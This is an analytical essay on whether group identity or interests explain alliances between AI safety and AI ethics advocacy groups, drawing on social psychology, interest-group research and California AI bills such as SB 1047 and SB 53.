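# Policy coalitions between AI safety and AI ethics advocates: do identity or interests explain them?

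## The two camps and why their alliances are evidence

In a policy coalition between AI safety and AI ethics advocates, two groups of critics of the AI industry back the same law or sign the same letter. The AI safety camp consists of people and organisations mainly concerned with catastrophic or existential harm from advanced AI, such as humans losing control of very capable systems. The AI ethics camp is mainly concerned with harms from AI already in use, such as discrimination, violations of rights and harm to workers. Both want governments to constrain AI companies. Since 2023 they have sometimes campaigned for the same law, sometimes kept apart and sometimes opposed each other.

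One possible explanation of that pattern is group identity, where each camp avoids the other because of who the other is. Another is interest, where groups ally when the benefits of an alliance outweigh the drawbacks. A third is shared belief, where people work together because they agree about the problem and its remedy. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), which appeared after an open letter calling for a pause in AI training had split the field, described "a nascent, identity-based conflict" between the groups. The test of that description is what the groups have done when legislators were considering an actual law.

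### Concerns, institutions and demands

The safety camp grew out of philosophy. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that an AI far more capable than humans could end in catastrophe unless people first learned to control it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned that worry into engineering questions. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good, made a moral case for treating them as urgent.

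The Center for AI Safety, one of the camp's institutions, says its mission is to reduce "societal-scale risks" from AI, but its lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, talks to lawmakers about American leadership in AI and threats to national security. The Future of Life Institute (2023), which calls itself the world's oldest and largest AI think tank, wrote that it would be foolhardy to go on "charging recklessly ahead". The camp usually demands that developers of the largest models publish safety plans, undergo outside audits and protect whistleblowers. Its most far-reaching demand is the prohibition on developing superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2025.

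Roytburg and Miller trace the ethics camp to critical theory and to science and technology studies, the social study of how people make and use technology. Safety researchers tend to see the problem as a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to see it as a system that reproduces old inequalities at scale. The ethics camp includes the Distributed AI Research Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded in 2021, and the AI Now Institute, which dates from 2017 and takes no money from corporate donors, according to Finn (2026), in *The Data Center Storm*. The camp's typical demands include bias audits, impact assessments and a right to challenge automated decisions. The AI Now Institute goes well beyond these in its 2025 road map, which would force firms to delete models trained on ill-gotten data, bar cloud companies from the market for foundation models and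 put new data centres under strict oversight.

Both camps want independent testing of AI systems, but they disagree about what the tests should look for. AI Now faulted the safety commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 for concentrating on dangers like bioweapons while passing over worker exploitation, privacy and copyright. AI Now's own concerns extend beyond bias. In its road map, it complains that "technically framed bias" and existential risk are both remote from most people's material lives, and it has a research area called Safety & Security. In November 2026 it publicised an interview in which its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, distinguished real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims". AI Now and the Center for AI Safety therefore both accept that AI systems can be dangerous, but they disagree about how credible the extinction scenarios are.

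Many of the organisations on support lists for AI bills belong to neither camp. They are generalist consumer, labour, child-safety, civil-rights or good-government groups that take positions on AI bills as well as many other issues.

### The divide in the research literature

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) is the fullest comparison of what the two fields write about. It compares 1,770 ethics papers, the complete proceedings of the field's two main conferences since 2018, with 1,780 safety papers. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected the safety papers from an earlier review and from a list of labs and individual researchers. One annotator read the titles and abstracts and assigned each paper up to three categories.

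Only the ethics papers dealt much with algorithmic management at work or the lack of recourse against automated decisions, and only the safety papers dealt much with AI systems that improve themselves or outsiders who maliciously tamper with the reward signals an AI agent learns from. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found seven kinds of risk that both fields study, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, malicious use and weak governance. The fields approach even these shared risks differently. Ethics papers mostly treat governance as a way to assign liability, while safety papers more often treat it as a way to make systems technically robust. The language of the two literatures has grown more alike over the years, with safety moving towards ethics more than the reverse, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose sound the same.

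They also distinguish four ways in which the fields deal with each other:

- Radical confrontation: active efforts to discredit the other side.
- Disengagement: refusing or withdrawing from any substantive exchange.
- Compartmentalised coexistence: sharing venues while pursuing separate agendas, with only rhetorical nods to the other's concerns.
- Critical bridging: mapping the disagreements openly and looking for joint work where the problems overlap.

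Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend critical bridging. The four modes are suggestive as descriptions of lobbying but hard to tell apart from outside. A public attack on the other camp's bill is plainly confrontation, and joint sponsorship after hard bargaining looks like bridging, but silence on the other camp's bill could be either disengagement or coexistence.

A bigger obstacle to inferring politics from this corpus is that the safety half includes papers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, whose lobbyists have often opposed safety campaigners. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also leave out funding and lobbying, while granting that such factors "may be the primary drivers of radical confrontation". If they are right, they have left out what matters most for coalitions.

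Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship in 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from twelve machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled papers and authors as safety or ethics by keyword. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors with the same label. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields. Five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics author pairs, compared with the 21.5% that Roytburg and Miller would expect if the labels were random.

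Those numbers establish a divide, but a smaller one than the headline figure suggests. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the paths, so most of that concentration comes from a few very prolific authors and would exist in any network of this shape. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors could reach each other within five steps, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety authors. The rate for ethics pairs was also lower than the rate for pairs with one author from each field. Of the authors with at least two papers, 51% had work that matched keywords from both fields.

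A low rate of co-authorship between the camps could result from dislike or from specialisation, since their members work in different departments and use different methods. Supporting a bill requires no shared method, so if the camps also rarely support the same bills, specialisation is a much weaker explanation.

### What a position on a bill reveals

Much of the quarrel between the camps has taken place on social media, which is poor evidence of motive. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh observe that shallow exchanges there harden divisions and can crowd out people with mixed or uncertain views, so a sample of posts will come mostly from people who have taken a side. Posts can also sound friendlier than their writers feel. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, an advocacy group then promoting an AI safety bill in California, and a sheriff's deputy served the papers on its general counsel at dinner. Encode's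 founder, Sneha Revanur, later posted a statement so mild that Qureshi (2026), interviewing her for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, asked whether she had been trying to appease the company. Revanur replied that Encode would meet OpenAI's lobbyists in every state capital and wanted to keep a working relationship.

A formal position on a bill has a date, so one can check what the group knew and who else had already signed. It also refers to a fixed text, so an outsider can check which clauses serve the group's declared aims. Taking a position also requires work and carries risk. Encode's general counsel reads the child-safety bills that partners ask the group to endorse, looking for conflicts with free speech, and Encode keeps internal "bright lines" on what it will not support. The subpoena is an example of the risk. Encode received it while sponsoring the California bill and after filing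 a court brief in the litigation over OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI called it routine litigation, but Revanur recalls worrying that private conversations with legislators would leak.

Political scientists have relied on this sort of evidence for some time. Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz use the economists' term "revealed preferences" for what a group appears to want, judging by what it does. Hall introduced a dataset of over 13 million positions that interest groups and individuals had stated on bills in 17 American state legislatures over 25 years. Positions on bills are useful for studying identity because a bill's text stays the same whoever supports it. When a group stays away from a rival's bill that would clearly serve its own goals, identity becomes a plausible explanation.

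A group's position on a bill, or its silence, is not conclusive evidence of its views. Silence can mean hostility, but small organisations are silent on most bills because nobody on the staff has read them. A group may also endorse a bill it cares little about because a partner asked. Public lists of positions are incomplete, and Lorenz, Furnas and Crosson (2020) point out in *Large-N bill positions data from MapLight.org* that the coverage of one widely used collection depends on how its compilers did their research. Formal positions can also be misleading. Revanur says that OpenAI had dropped its formal opposition to the California bill while still lobbying against it.

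### Sorting the organisations

Any claim of the form "ethics groups stayed away from this bill" depends on who counts as an ethics group. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, ran into the same difficulty with individuals. They surveyed 93 researchers and chose four labels (technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative) because safety and ethics alone would have left some people out. For organisations that lobby, two camps and a generalist category will do, under these rules:

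- The main concern decides the camp, and the evidence for it is the group's mission statement together with its record of campaigns.
- The label must not come from the position under study. If backing a frontier-AI bill (one that regulates the developers of the largest general models) made a group a safety group, nobody could ever find an ethics group that backed one.
- The label applies at a date, because organisations change.
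- A body that would be doing much the same work if nobody had invented AI is a generalist.

The Future of Life Institute fits the last rule a little less neatly because it also campaigns on nuclear weapons. It still belongs in the safety camp because its concern throughout is catastrophe.

Encode is the hardest case. Revanur founded it as Encode Justice in July 2020, at age 15, to fight a California ballot measure that would have used an algorithm to help decide who got bail. Critics called the algorithm racially biased. The Star's *'Adults have failed'* (2021) described a "youth digital rights group" that was turning to exam-proctoring software and the profiling of students. On that record, it clearly belonged in the ethics camp.

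By October 2023 Encode Justice was working on the concerns of both camps. Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023) called for federal licensing under which independent evaluators would test for both discrimination and loss of control. On its website, Encode Justice criticised "AI factionalism" and listed algorithmic bias beside the loss of human control. In June 2024 the digital-rights organisation EFF still welcomed Encode Justice's student chapters as allies in a network of local groups (EFF 2024). Yet in the 2026 interview Revanur describes herself as an outlier "in AI safety circles" and says she aims to build power for "the cause of AI safety". Encode also presents its fight in Washington as a defence of "state-level AI safety regulation". Revanur attributes her shift to using ChatGPT every day, which convinced her that she had underestimated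 what AI would be able to do, rather than to any particular argument. It makes sense to classify Encode as an ethics group until 2022, mixed in 2023 and 2024, and a safety group from 2025.

Economic Security Project is hard to classify for a different reason. Nelson (2026) reports in *California guaranteed income advocacy group recommends permanent policy* that the group began in 2016 to promote direct cash payments and has helped create more than 100 guaranteed-income pilots. The group's *A bold economic agenda for the Golden State* adds the goal of fighting corporate concentration. Neither goal requires AI, so the group is a generalist.

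Its California affiliate nevertheless co-sponsored SB 1047, the frontier-AI bill that the state's governor vetoed in 2024. Economic Security California Action (2024) justified this by citing CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the bill would have created, as a counterweight to companies seeking "market dominance". When the state senate passed the bill that May, the group's statement again began with the cluster, though it also welcomed the safety testing. AI Now talks about the industry in similar terms, so someone who sorted groups by rhetoric instead of mission could reasonably place Economic Security California Action in the ethics camp.

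The choice of labels determines whether SB 53, the successor bill that became law in 2025, looks like a model of cooperation between the camps. The California Senate Judiciary Committee lists three sponsors: Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Under the rules above, the first two are safety groups and the third is a generalist, so no ethics group sponsored the bill. If Encode keeps its 2021 label and Economic Security California Action is classed as an ethics group, the bill has two ethics sponsors and one safety sponsor. Oakland Privacy, an anti-surveillance group that supported the bill, raises the same problem on a smaller scale. It is a generalist if classified by its subject, surveillance by any means, but an ethics group if classified by the harm that AI surveillance does now.

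For SB 53 the date rule settles most of this, since Encode had moved by 2025. SB 1047 is harder because Encode was then in its mixed period. The bill's sponsors included Encode, the economic group and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose policy analyst joined Encode's political director on Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Precision-Guided Podcast* to discuss the campaign. If Encode counts as an ethics group, its sponsorship is evidence that the camps could share a bill at the height of their quarrel. If it counts as a safety group, the sponsor list doesn't show whether ethics organisations would ally with safety groups. Any conclusion drawn from the list should be dropped if it doesn't hold under both labels.

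## The identity account and what it predicts

According to the identity account, people in AI safety and AI ethics organisations sort themselves and others into camps, much as researchers do when studying them, and this limits whom they will work with, even on a measure that would serve their goals.

The evidence for the identity account comes from social psychology and sociology. The subjects of the classic studies were schoolboys, students, vegetarians, Victorian scientists and people living through a national conflict, not AI campaigners. The finding that group membership changes how people treat the same offer may still apply to AI campaigners.

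### Minimal groups

One established theory held that groups clash when they compete for limited resources. Henri Tajfel, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, wanted to find out whether people would favour their own group without such competition. Otten (2016) recounts in *The Minimal Group Paradigm and its maximal impact in research* that Tajfel and his colleagues planned to start with almost meaningless groups and add features until discrimination appeared, but it appeared before they had added any.

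In experiments published in 1971, Henri Tajfel and his colleagues told teenage schoolboys that they were being grouped by trivial criteria, which were their estimates of numbers of dots in the first experiment and their preference for paintings by Klee or Kandinsky in the second. The samples were small, with 64 boys in the first experiment, according to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*, and 48 in the second, according to the same site's page on social identity theory. No boy knew who else was in his group. Each then chose among pairs of numbers on a grid, with each pair giving the points for two other anonymous boys. The boys thought that points would determine pay. They never awarded points to themselves, as Open Textbooks for Hong Kong notes, so nobody could profit directly from his own choices.

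The grids separated motives that usually go together. Suppose a boy can give 12 points to a member of his own group and 11 to a member of the other, or 11 and 9. The first choice gives both recipients more, while the second doubles his own group's lead from one point to two. Fairness strongly influenced the choices, but the boys reliably favoured their own group. In the second experiment, the size of the combined payout did not significantly affect how they divided the money. Their own group's payout mattered, but the gap between the groups had the clearest influence, and the boys widened it even when their own group got less.

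Tajfel and John Turner went on to develop social identity theory, which they published in 1979. It holds that people get part of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to, so they want those groups to compare well with others. They therefore value being ahead of another group even when it brings no practical benefit. For lobbying, the theory implies that an AI ethics organisation might decline to support a useful law if its passage would be a victory for the safety camp, or vice versa.

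Later research limits what we can conclude from these experiments. The boys may have expected others in their group to favour them in return, in which case they were acting out of self-interest. Otten also reports that the bias no longer appears reliably when people hand out punishments instead of rewards, so the experiments are better evidence for withholding support from a rival than for attacking it. *The minimal group paradigm: Categorization into two versus three groups* reports no discrimination when participants were divided into three groups, but it calls the study preliminary and notes that real groups often discriminate against several others at once.

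An experiment by Harvey and Bourhis, which Otten describes, is more favourable to the identity account. Participants divided play money between themselves, their own group and another group. They gave the most to themselves but still favoured their own group with what was left, so satisfying self-interest didn't remove the bias.

### Near rivals

Minimal groups have no history with each other, whereas the AI camps share opponents, audiences and some vocabulary. *Horizontal Hostility*, by White, Schmitt and Langer, found that similarity can make relations between groups worse. Members of minority groups tended to have relatively unfavourable attitudes towards a group that was similar to their own but more mainstream, a pattern that appeared among members of minority political parties in Greece. In another study, drawing attention to the mainstream majority made vegetarians warmer towards vegans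 but made vegans colder towards vegetarians.

The pattern doesn't always hold. In *Data from: Horizontal hostility among non-meat eaters* (2015), people who were vegetarian for ethical reasons rated health vegetarians poorly compared with vegans, as the theory predicts. But vegans unexpectedly preferred ethical vegetarians to health vegetarians when the researchers had not drawn attention to meat-eaters. A shared motive apparently mattered too, and that is closer to shared belief than to identity.

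If the AI camps behave like these groups, the camp further from the mainstream should be the more reluctant partner.

### Boundary work

Groups also have to maintain the line between themselves and their rivals. *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983) uses the term "boundary-work" for the way scientists credit science with selected qualities to set it apart from another activity. The qualities they choose depend on the rival. John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London, presented science as empirical and useful when he compared it with religion, but as theoretical and valuable for its own sake when he compared it with engineering.

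Gieryn's account of phrenology is the closest parallel to the AI camps, because both sides claimed the same title. In early 19th-century Edinburgh, phrenologists, who judged character from bumps on the skull, called themselves scientists, as did the anatomists who despised them. The anatomists accused them of having religious ambitions, holding untestable theories and relying on popular opinion. Edinburgh University denied the leading phrenologist, George Combe, its chair of logic. Scientists later used some ideas from phrenology's founder, Franz Joseph Gall, in physiological psychology, but they did not admit Combe to their community. In AI policy, the equivalent would be a group that declines to sign a rival's letter and then issues its own with much the same demands.

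Gieryn only partly supports the identity account, since he thought scientists draw boundaries to win authority, money and freedom from outside control. In 1982 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences separated basic research from technology when arguing against government restrictions on scientific communication. In the same report, it emphasised how much basic research contributes to technology when justifying public funding. The panel seems to have moved the boundary to suit its interests. Gieryn didn't accuse the scientists of bad faith, because science really is both pure and applied, and he denied that interests alone could explain their rhetoric. An identity theorist might add that a boundary is hard to remove once people have built careers on one side of it, but Gieryn's cases don't establish that.

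### How the sponsor's name changes support

In *Party Over Policy* (2003), Geoffrey Cohen, then a psychologist at Yale, tested whether people judge a policy by its content or by who backs it. In the first of four experiments, he gave liberal and conservative students a fake newspaper report about a welfare proposal. Some read about a generous scheme that paid almost $800 a month to a family with one child and provided full medical insurance, food stamps and a guaranteed job when benefits ended. Others read about a harsh scheme that paid $250 a month, with a lifetime limit of 18 months. The report attributed the proposal to either Democrats or Republicans, with 95% of that party's House members and 10% of the other's in favour.

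On a seven-point scale of support, liberals gave an average of 5.46 to plans that Democrats backed and 3.15 to plans that Republicans backed. Conservatives gave 5.49 to Republican plans and 2.69 to Democratic ones. Whether the plan was generous or harsh had no direct effect on either group's support.

In the second experiment, liberals who heard nothing about the parties preferred the generous plan, rating it 4.75 and the harsh one 3.31. Those who were told the parties' positions rated a harsh plan with Democratic support 5.00 and a generous plan with Republican support 3.20. Students who considered themselves knowledgeable about welfare were just as susceptible to the influence of party support. In a third experiment, conservatives showed the corresponding reversal, and those who knew the parties' positions reported reading just as carefully as those who didn't. Cohen concluded from the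 fourth experiment that a party's endorsement changes what people assume about a policy's factual details and which moral values they associate with it.

The students denied that this had happened to them. They attributed their opinions mainly to the details of the proposal and their own philosophy of government, though they believed that other people, especially their ideological adversaries, would follow their party. So when an advocacy group explains why it didn't sign something, even a sincere explanation can't rule out that the group was reacting to who else had signed.

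Cohen's samples were small, with 79 students in the first experiment and 54 in the second, and the students read a news report, not a bill. He also expected group influence to be limited when a policy's merits are clear. The NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes newer research by Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London. They found that clear information about a policy makes people less likely to follow their party, while encouraging them to think harder has no measurable effect. Advocacy groups often have staff who read bills closely, so a sponsor's name should influence them less than it influenced Cohen's students. The name should matter most for short open letters and statements of principle, which leave a lot to interpretation.

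Psychologists have also studied reactive devaluation, in which people think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. Ross (1995) discussed the effect in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*, and Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) tested it with real peace plans in *Reactive devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" peace proposal*. Israeli Jews rated an Israeli plan lower when told it came from the Palestinians than when told it came from the Israeli government. In a second study, both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs devalued a Palestinian plan when they thought it came from the other side. Jewish hawks, but not Jewish doves, also considered a proposal bad for their own people when they thought the dovish Israeli government had written it. For the hawks, then, a political division within Israel mattered as well as the national one.

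Devaluing an opponent's proposal can be sensible, because support for a complicated text from someone with opposed aims is some evidence that it contains something bad for you. Cohen's students likewise had reason to think that their own party shared their values. Both sets of results are compatible with the belief account. But the sponsor's name is weaker evidence the better you know the text. The most convincing evidence of an identity effect would come from a group that had read a bill closely, agreed with its clauses and still refused to support it because of the sponsor.

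### Us and them in AI policy

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, apply this kind of reasoning to the AI camps, which they call Ethics and Alignment. They worry about "ideological sorting", in which people's opinions get forced into mutually exclusive groups. Sorting makes people easier to stereotype and leaves less room for those with mixed views, and they warn that the stereotypes could become self-fulfilling. They considered the subject sensitive enough to withhold some references and the names of people who had commented on their draft.

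Many of the grievances they catalogue are about the people in the other camp. Critics in the ethics camp describe the safety camp as elitist, homogeneous and driven by a flawed ideology, and complain that it disregards their expertise. People in the safety camp complain that critics dismiss them as pseudo-religious and punish them socially for raising concerns in good faith. These complaints have little to do with whether a particular clause in a bill would help. Yet according to Bristow and colleagues, both camps want robust regulation, believe that technology companies usually don't take responsibility seriously, and support many of the same policies. If identity were keeping the camps apart, we would expect this antagonism despite their similar demands.

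But Bristow and colleagues don't treat identity as the whole explanation. They describe the camps' different estimates of the risk of uncontrollable AI, a difference of belief, as arguably one of the root differences. They also record complaints that the safety camp draws funding and attention away from present harms, which fits the interest account. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) says that money and competition contribute to the divide but aren't its only causes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that anthropologists could examine whether the tensions come less from values than from differences between the camps' parent disciplines.

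Bristow and colleagues also emphasise that there are many more than two groups, including open-source developers, security professionals and libertarians, and that political and demographic identities cut across the camps. They cite collaborations between the camps, such as open letters on non-consensual deepfakes and on legal protection for independent evaluators. If the results of the experiment with three minimal groups apply here, the camps should find it easier to appear together in a broad coalition than as the only two partners.

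One proposed remedy is more "surprising validators", people who publicly agree with the other side or disagree with their own. Cohen's first experiment offers some support. Unexpectedly, students rated plans higher when their backers were acting out of character, such as when Republicans supported a generous plan. An ethics group that endorses a safety bill might therefore make it easier for other ethics groups to follow.

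### Four predictions

The identity account makes four predictions about policy coalitions between the camps. They apply only when a measure offers a group something it wants, since otherwise the group's interests are enough to explain why it stayed away.

- The camps will publish separate letters even when their demands are similar. This is the pattern of the anatomists and phrenologists, in which one side adopts ideas from the other but won't share a platform. If the letters differ as much in their demands as in their signatories, the prediction fails.
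- A group will stay silent on a rival's bill even when the bill would help it. Silence is likelier than open opposition, because minimal-group bias is more reliable for rewards than for punishments. The group must have been active on comparable bills, or its silence could be due to a lack of staff.
- Groups will ally more easily with distant organisations than with the near rival. An ethics group might join a trade union or a conservative child-safety group on a bill while avoiding a safety group whose policy aims are closer to its own.
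- Support will change with the sponsor. If a new organisation takes over a bill and the text stays much the same, some groups will change their positions. This is the closest match to the experiments but the hardest to observe, because sponsors and clauses usually change together.

The identity account can be right even if the camps sometimes cooperate. A boy who chose 11 points for his own group and 9 for the other gave up only one of the 12 points his group could have had. Groups might similarly accept a small loss, but not a large one, to avoid a rival. The identity penalty, meaning the added drawback of merely appearing beside a rival, should therefore make the most difference when a bill is only modestly useful to the group.

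### Why the predictions have to come first

Group psychology can also explain cooperation. In *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict*, Sherif (1958) had two groups compete until they avoided each other even in pleasant activities. He then gave them goals that both wanted and neither could reach alone, and the conflict subsided. Otten describes a more recent study in which people built an object from instructions. They did better when they thought the instructions came from a member of their own group, but the difference shrank once the researchers introduced a wider category that included both groups.

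Both camps of AI campaigners can share a wider identity of this kind, as critics of the AI industry. A theorist can then attribute a quarrel to their separate identities or an alliance to the shared one, so neither outcome tests the explanation. A powerful common opponent makes the problem worse, because Sherif's findings suggest that it would bring the camps together, while those of White and colleagues suggest that it could make the less mainstream camp even more hostile to the other.

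This is a serious objection. Meeting it requires settling some questions before looking at who signed, most importantly which identity was active at the time. The evidence for that has to predate the alliance, such as how the groups described themselves and each other in the preceding months, or whether they had already formed a joint organisation. If they began to use a common label only after joining forces, the label may be a result of the alliance and can't explain it.

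Testing the prediction about near rivals requires deciding which groups are near each other and which camp is more mainstream. The complaints that Bristow and colleagues record suggest that the safety camp has more money and better access to government, so ethics groups should be the more reluctant partners. Judging by ties to established civil-rights organisations might lead to the opposite conclusion. Either measure is defensible, but an analyst has to use the same one for every bill.

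To test the prediction about silence, researchers need to establish how much the bill offered the group by comparing its clauses with demands the group published before the bill existed. They also need to set a fixed period in which the group could have taken a position. To test the prediction about letters, they need a standard for how similar two sets of demands must be. The prediction about sponsors is the hardest to reinterpret, provided that researchers decide in advance which changes to a bill are too small to explain a change in support.

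## The interest account and what it predicts

According to the interest account, groups in the two camps ally when they expect to gain more than they lose. An ethics group could dislike everything about a safety group and still endorse its bill, if the bill did enough for the ethics group's aims. It could also get on well with the safety group but stay out of a coalition because it had nothing to gain.

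### Three kinds of interest

A group has an interest in achieving its policy goals. AI Now's goals would include strict oversight of new data centres, and the Future of Life Institute's would include a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

The organisation also has to survive, which requires money, staff, members, press coverage and a reason for legislators to call it rather than a competitor. Two groups with overlapping goals may compete for all of these.

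Finally, the people a group represents have material stakes. Union members can lose their jobs to automation, and a faulty screening algorithm can keep a tenant from getting a flat. Safety groups have less of this kind of interest behind them because everyone would benefit from avoiding a catastrophe, so no particular set of people has a special reason to pay for the work.

These interests can conflict. *Interest group competition and coalition formation* (Holyoke, 2009) models lobbyists whose groups want incompatible things. A lobbyist has to represent the group's members and please legislators, but can gain resources by joining competitors instead of fighting them. Holyoke tested the model on interviews with lobbyists about six issues that Congress took up between 1999 and 2002, and found that members had only limited power to constrain their lobbyists.

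Suppose a frontier-AI bill protects whistleblowers, and an ethics group has many technology workers among its members. The bill would advance the group's goals and protect its members, but the group's main funder thinks extinction risk is hype and might not renew the grant if the group endorses it. Whether the group endorses the bill or stays silent, someone could say it followed its interests, so the claim has little content until they specify which interest they mean.

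### When groups join alliances

Political scientists have studied how groups decide whether to join coalitions for decades, mostly in fields far from AI. Hojnacki (1997), in *Interest groups' decisions to join alliances or work alone*, proposed that an organisation weighs how much an alliance would improve its chances against the drawbacks, especially the risk of losing its distinct identity among other groups and politicians. Hojnacki tested the model on groups' decisions to join coalitions using probit analysis, a statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, and also interviewed the groups' representatives.

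Hojnacki found that the drawbacks of an alliance tended to outweigh the benefits when a group had only a narrow interest in the issue, or when its potential allies signalled that they had little to contribute. Alliances looked more attractive when they included an organisation that others considered pivotal to success, when the group perceived strong organised opposition, or when it had "expressive interests", meaning that it campaigned for a cause or a set of values rather than an economic benefit. Most organisations in both AI camps have expressive interests and face strong opposition, so Hojnacki's results suggest that they should ally fairly readily. But an ethics group that cares about only one clause of a frontier-AI bill has a narrow interest, which should make it less likely to join an alliance.

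A simplified version of this reasoning is that a group supports a bill if

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *V* > *C*

where *p*₁ is the bill's chance of passing with the group's support, *p*₀ is its chance without that support, *V* is how much the group values the law, and *C* is the cost of joining. If the group's support would raise the chance from 30% to 35%, the group should accept a cost of up to 5% of what the law is worth to it. If the bill is certain to pass or certain to fail, the group's support makes no difference, and even a tiny cost is a reason to stay out.

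A group may stay silent on a useful bill because it expects the bill to pass without its help, so its silence is not necessarily a sign of rivalry. Hojnacki's later article, *Organized interests' advocacy behavior in alliances*, discusses similar free-riding inside coalitions, where members can rely on their allies' work. One reason to contribute anyway is that potential allies use a group's record to judge how it will behave in future alliances.

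An alliance between groups that usually disagree may be especially valuable because, as Heaney and Leifeld (2017) point out in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions*, it signals to policymakers that the members have resolved their differences. They studied prominent groups working on US health policy and found that groups contributed more to coalitions whose members had ties to both political parties. They measured how much groups contributed to coalitions, not whether they joined. Still, if legislators respond to AI coalitions in the same way, the camps' public quarrel makes their joint endorsement more valuable.

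Pritoni, Bitonti and Montalbano (2025), in *Lobbying coalitions and their determinants*, reviewed four decades of this research. They found 16 articles that tested why individual groups join coalitions, and the evidence supported 57 of the 77 hypotheses in those articles. It supported six of seven hypotheses that groups ally more on conflictual or prominent issues, and all three that third parties help bring allies together. Support was weaker for the idea that groups ally when they face competition or external challenges, at 10 of 16 hypotheses. That category includes competition for resources as well as political threats, so it is only a rough test of whether a common enemy unites people.

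Pritoni and colleagues left out studies that counted groups as allies merely for taking the same side. Their findings are therefore about groups that coordinate, whereas a safety group and an ethics group could both appear on a bill's support list without ever having spoken. Jointly sponsoring a bill is better evidence of an alliance than appearing on the same list. Pritoni and colleagues also report contradictory evidence on whether coalitions make groups more influential. The interest account is compatible with this evidence because it requires only that groups expect to benefit.

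Lobbying customs also differ from place to place. Mahoney (2007), in *Networking vs. Allying*, used interviews with 149 lobbyists working on 47 issues in the United States and the European Union, and found that formal coalitions were much rarer in the EU. If the AI safety and ethics camps formed no joint organisation in Brussels, that would be weaker evidence of hostility between them than if they formed none in California.

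### Bootleggers and Baptists

Groups can want the same rule for different reasons. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle called this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", referring to American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers profited because the laws shut their legal competitors for the day. The two groups didn't have to agree about alcohol, or even meet. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass a law that also made the bootleggers money.

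The American campaign for pure food in the late 19th century had a similar mixture of backers. *Social movement coalitions* (Van Dyke and Amos, 2017) summarises Haydu's study of how the Farmers' Alliance, the Woman's Christian Temperance Union and the National Consumers' League worked together. The farmers felt threatened by big business in the East. The temperance campaigners thought impure food gave people diseased appetites and led them to drink, and the consumers' league thought women should act as protectors of the household. Haydu concluded that these differences helped make a broader coalition possible. By analogy, a safety group and an ethics group could support the same audit requirement, one to detect dangerous capabilities and the other to detect discrimination, without settling which matters more.

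Yandle's pattern also explains a suspicion that keeps the camps apart. Some ethics advocates argue that talk of extinction suits the technology companies, which would make safety campaigners the Baptists and the companies the bootleggers. For example, a strict licensing system might protect large developers from smaller competitors. If the companies want that protection, we would expect them to lobby for the clauses that safety groups ask for. But Transformer's 2024 article *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* describes OpenAI as calling for regulation in public while lobbying to weaken the EU AI Act. That is hard to reconcile with the suspicion, at least for OpenAI and that law.

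### A common opponent

The Transformer article, whose author belongs to the safety camp, makes the most direct case that the camps' interests coincide. The author concedes that safety groups were spending more on advocacy, but still far less than the technology companies. An IBM lobbyist had said the company had around ten full-time lobbyists working on AI, and the author counted thirty at Meta. In Europe, two-thirds of the meetings that members of the European Parliament held about AI in 2023 were with industry and trade associations, according to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. The journalist Garrison Lovely made a similar argument in *Jacobin* in January 2024, describing a contest between trillion-dollar companies and the civil society groups trying to restrain them.

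On this view, the camps' quarrel helps the industry. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, had urged people to concentrate on current problems instead of "speculative future risks". The Transformer author doubted that Meta cared about present harms and suspected it of encouraging the quarrel to prevent any regulation. The article offers no direct evidence of Meta's motive, though a company that wanted no regulation would benefit from divided critics.

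The argument is stronger for defending existing rules than for passing new ones. If companies are trying to abolish rules that both camps value, both lose by failing to cooperate. But sharing an opponent doesn't mean the camps agree on which new rules to pass. Their remedies may even conflict, because restricting advanced AI to a few closely supervised developers could reduce the risk of catastrophe while concentrating power in the companies that the ethics camp wants to weaken. Companies can also make concessions to one side. If Meta had offered real transparency rules in return for dropping controls on frontier models, accepting might have served an ethics group's goals.

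### Competition for attention

The distraction argument is an objection to the idea that both camps gain when either one does. According to this argument, attention is limited, so concern about future catastrophe draws it away from harms that AI is already causing. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The UK House of Lords likewise said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, as *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts.

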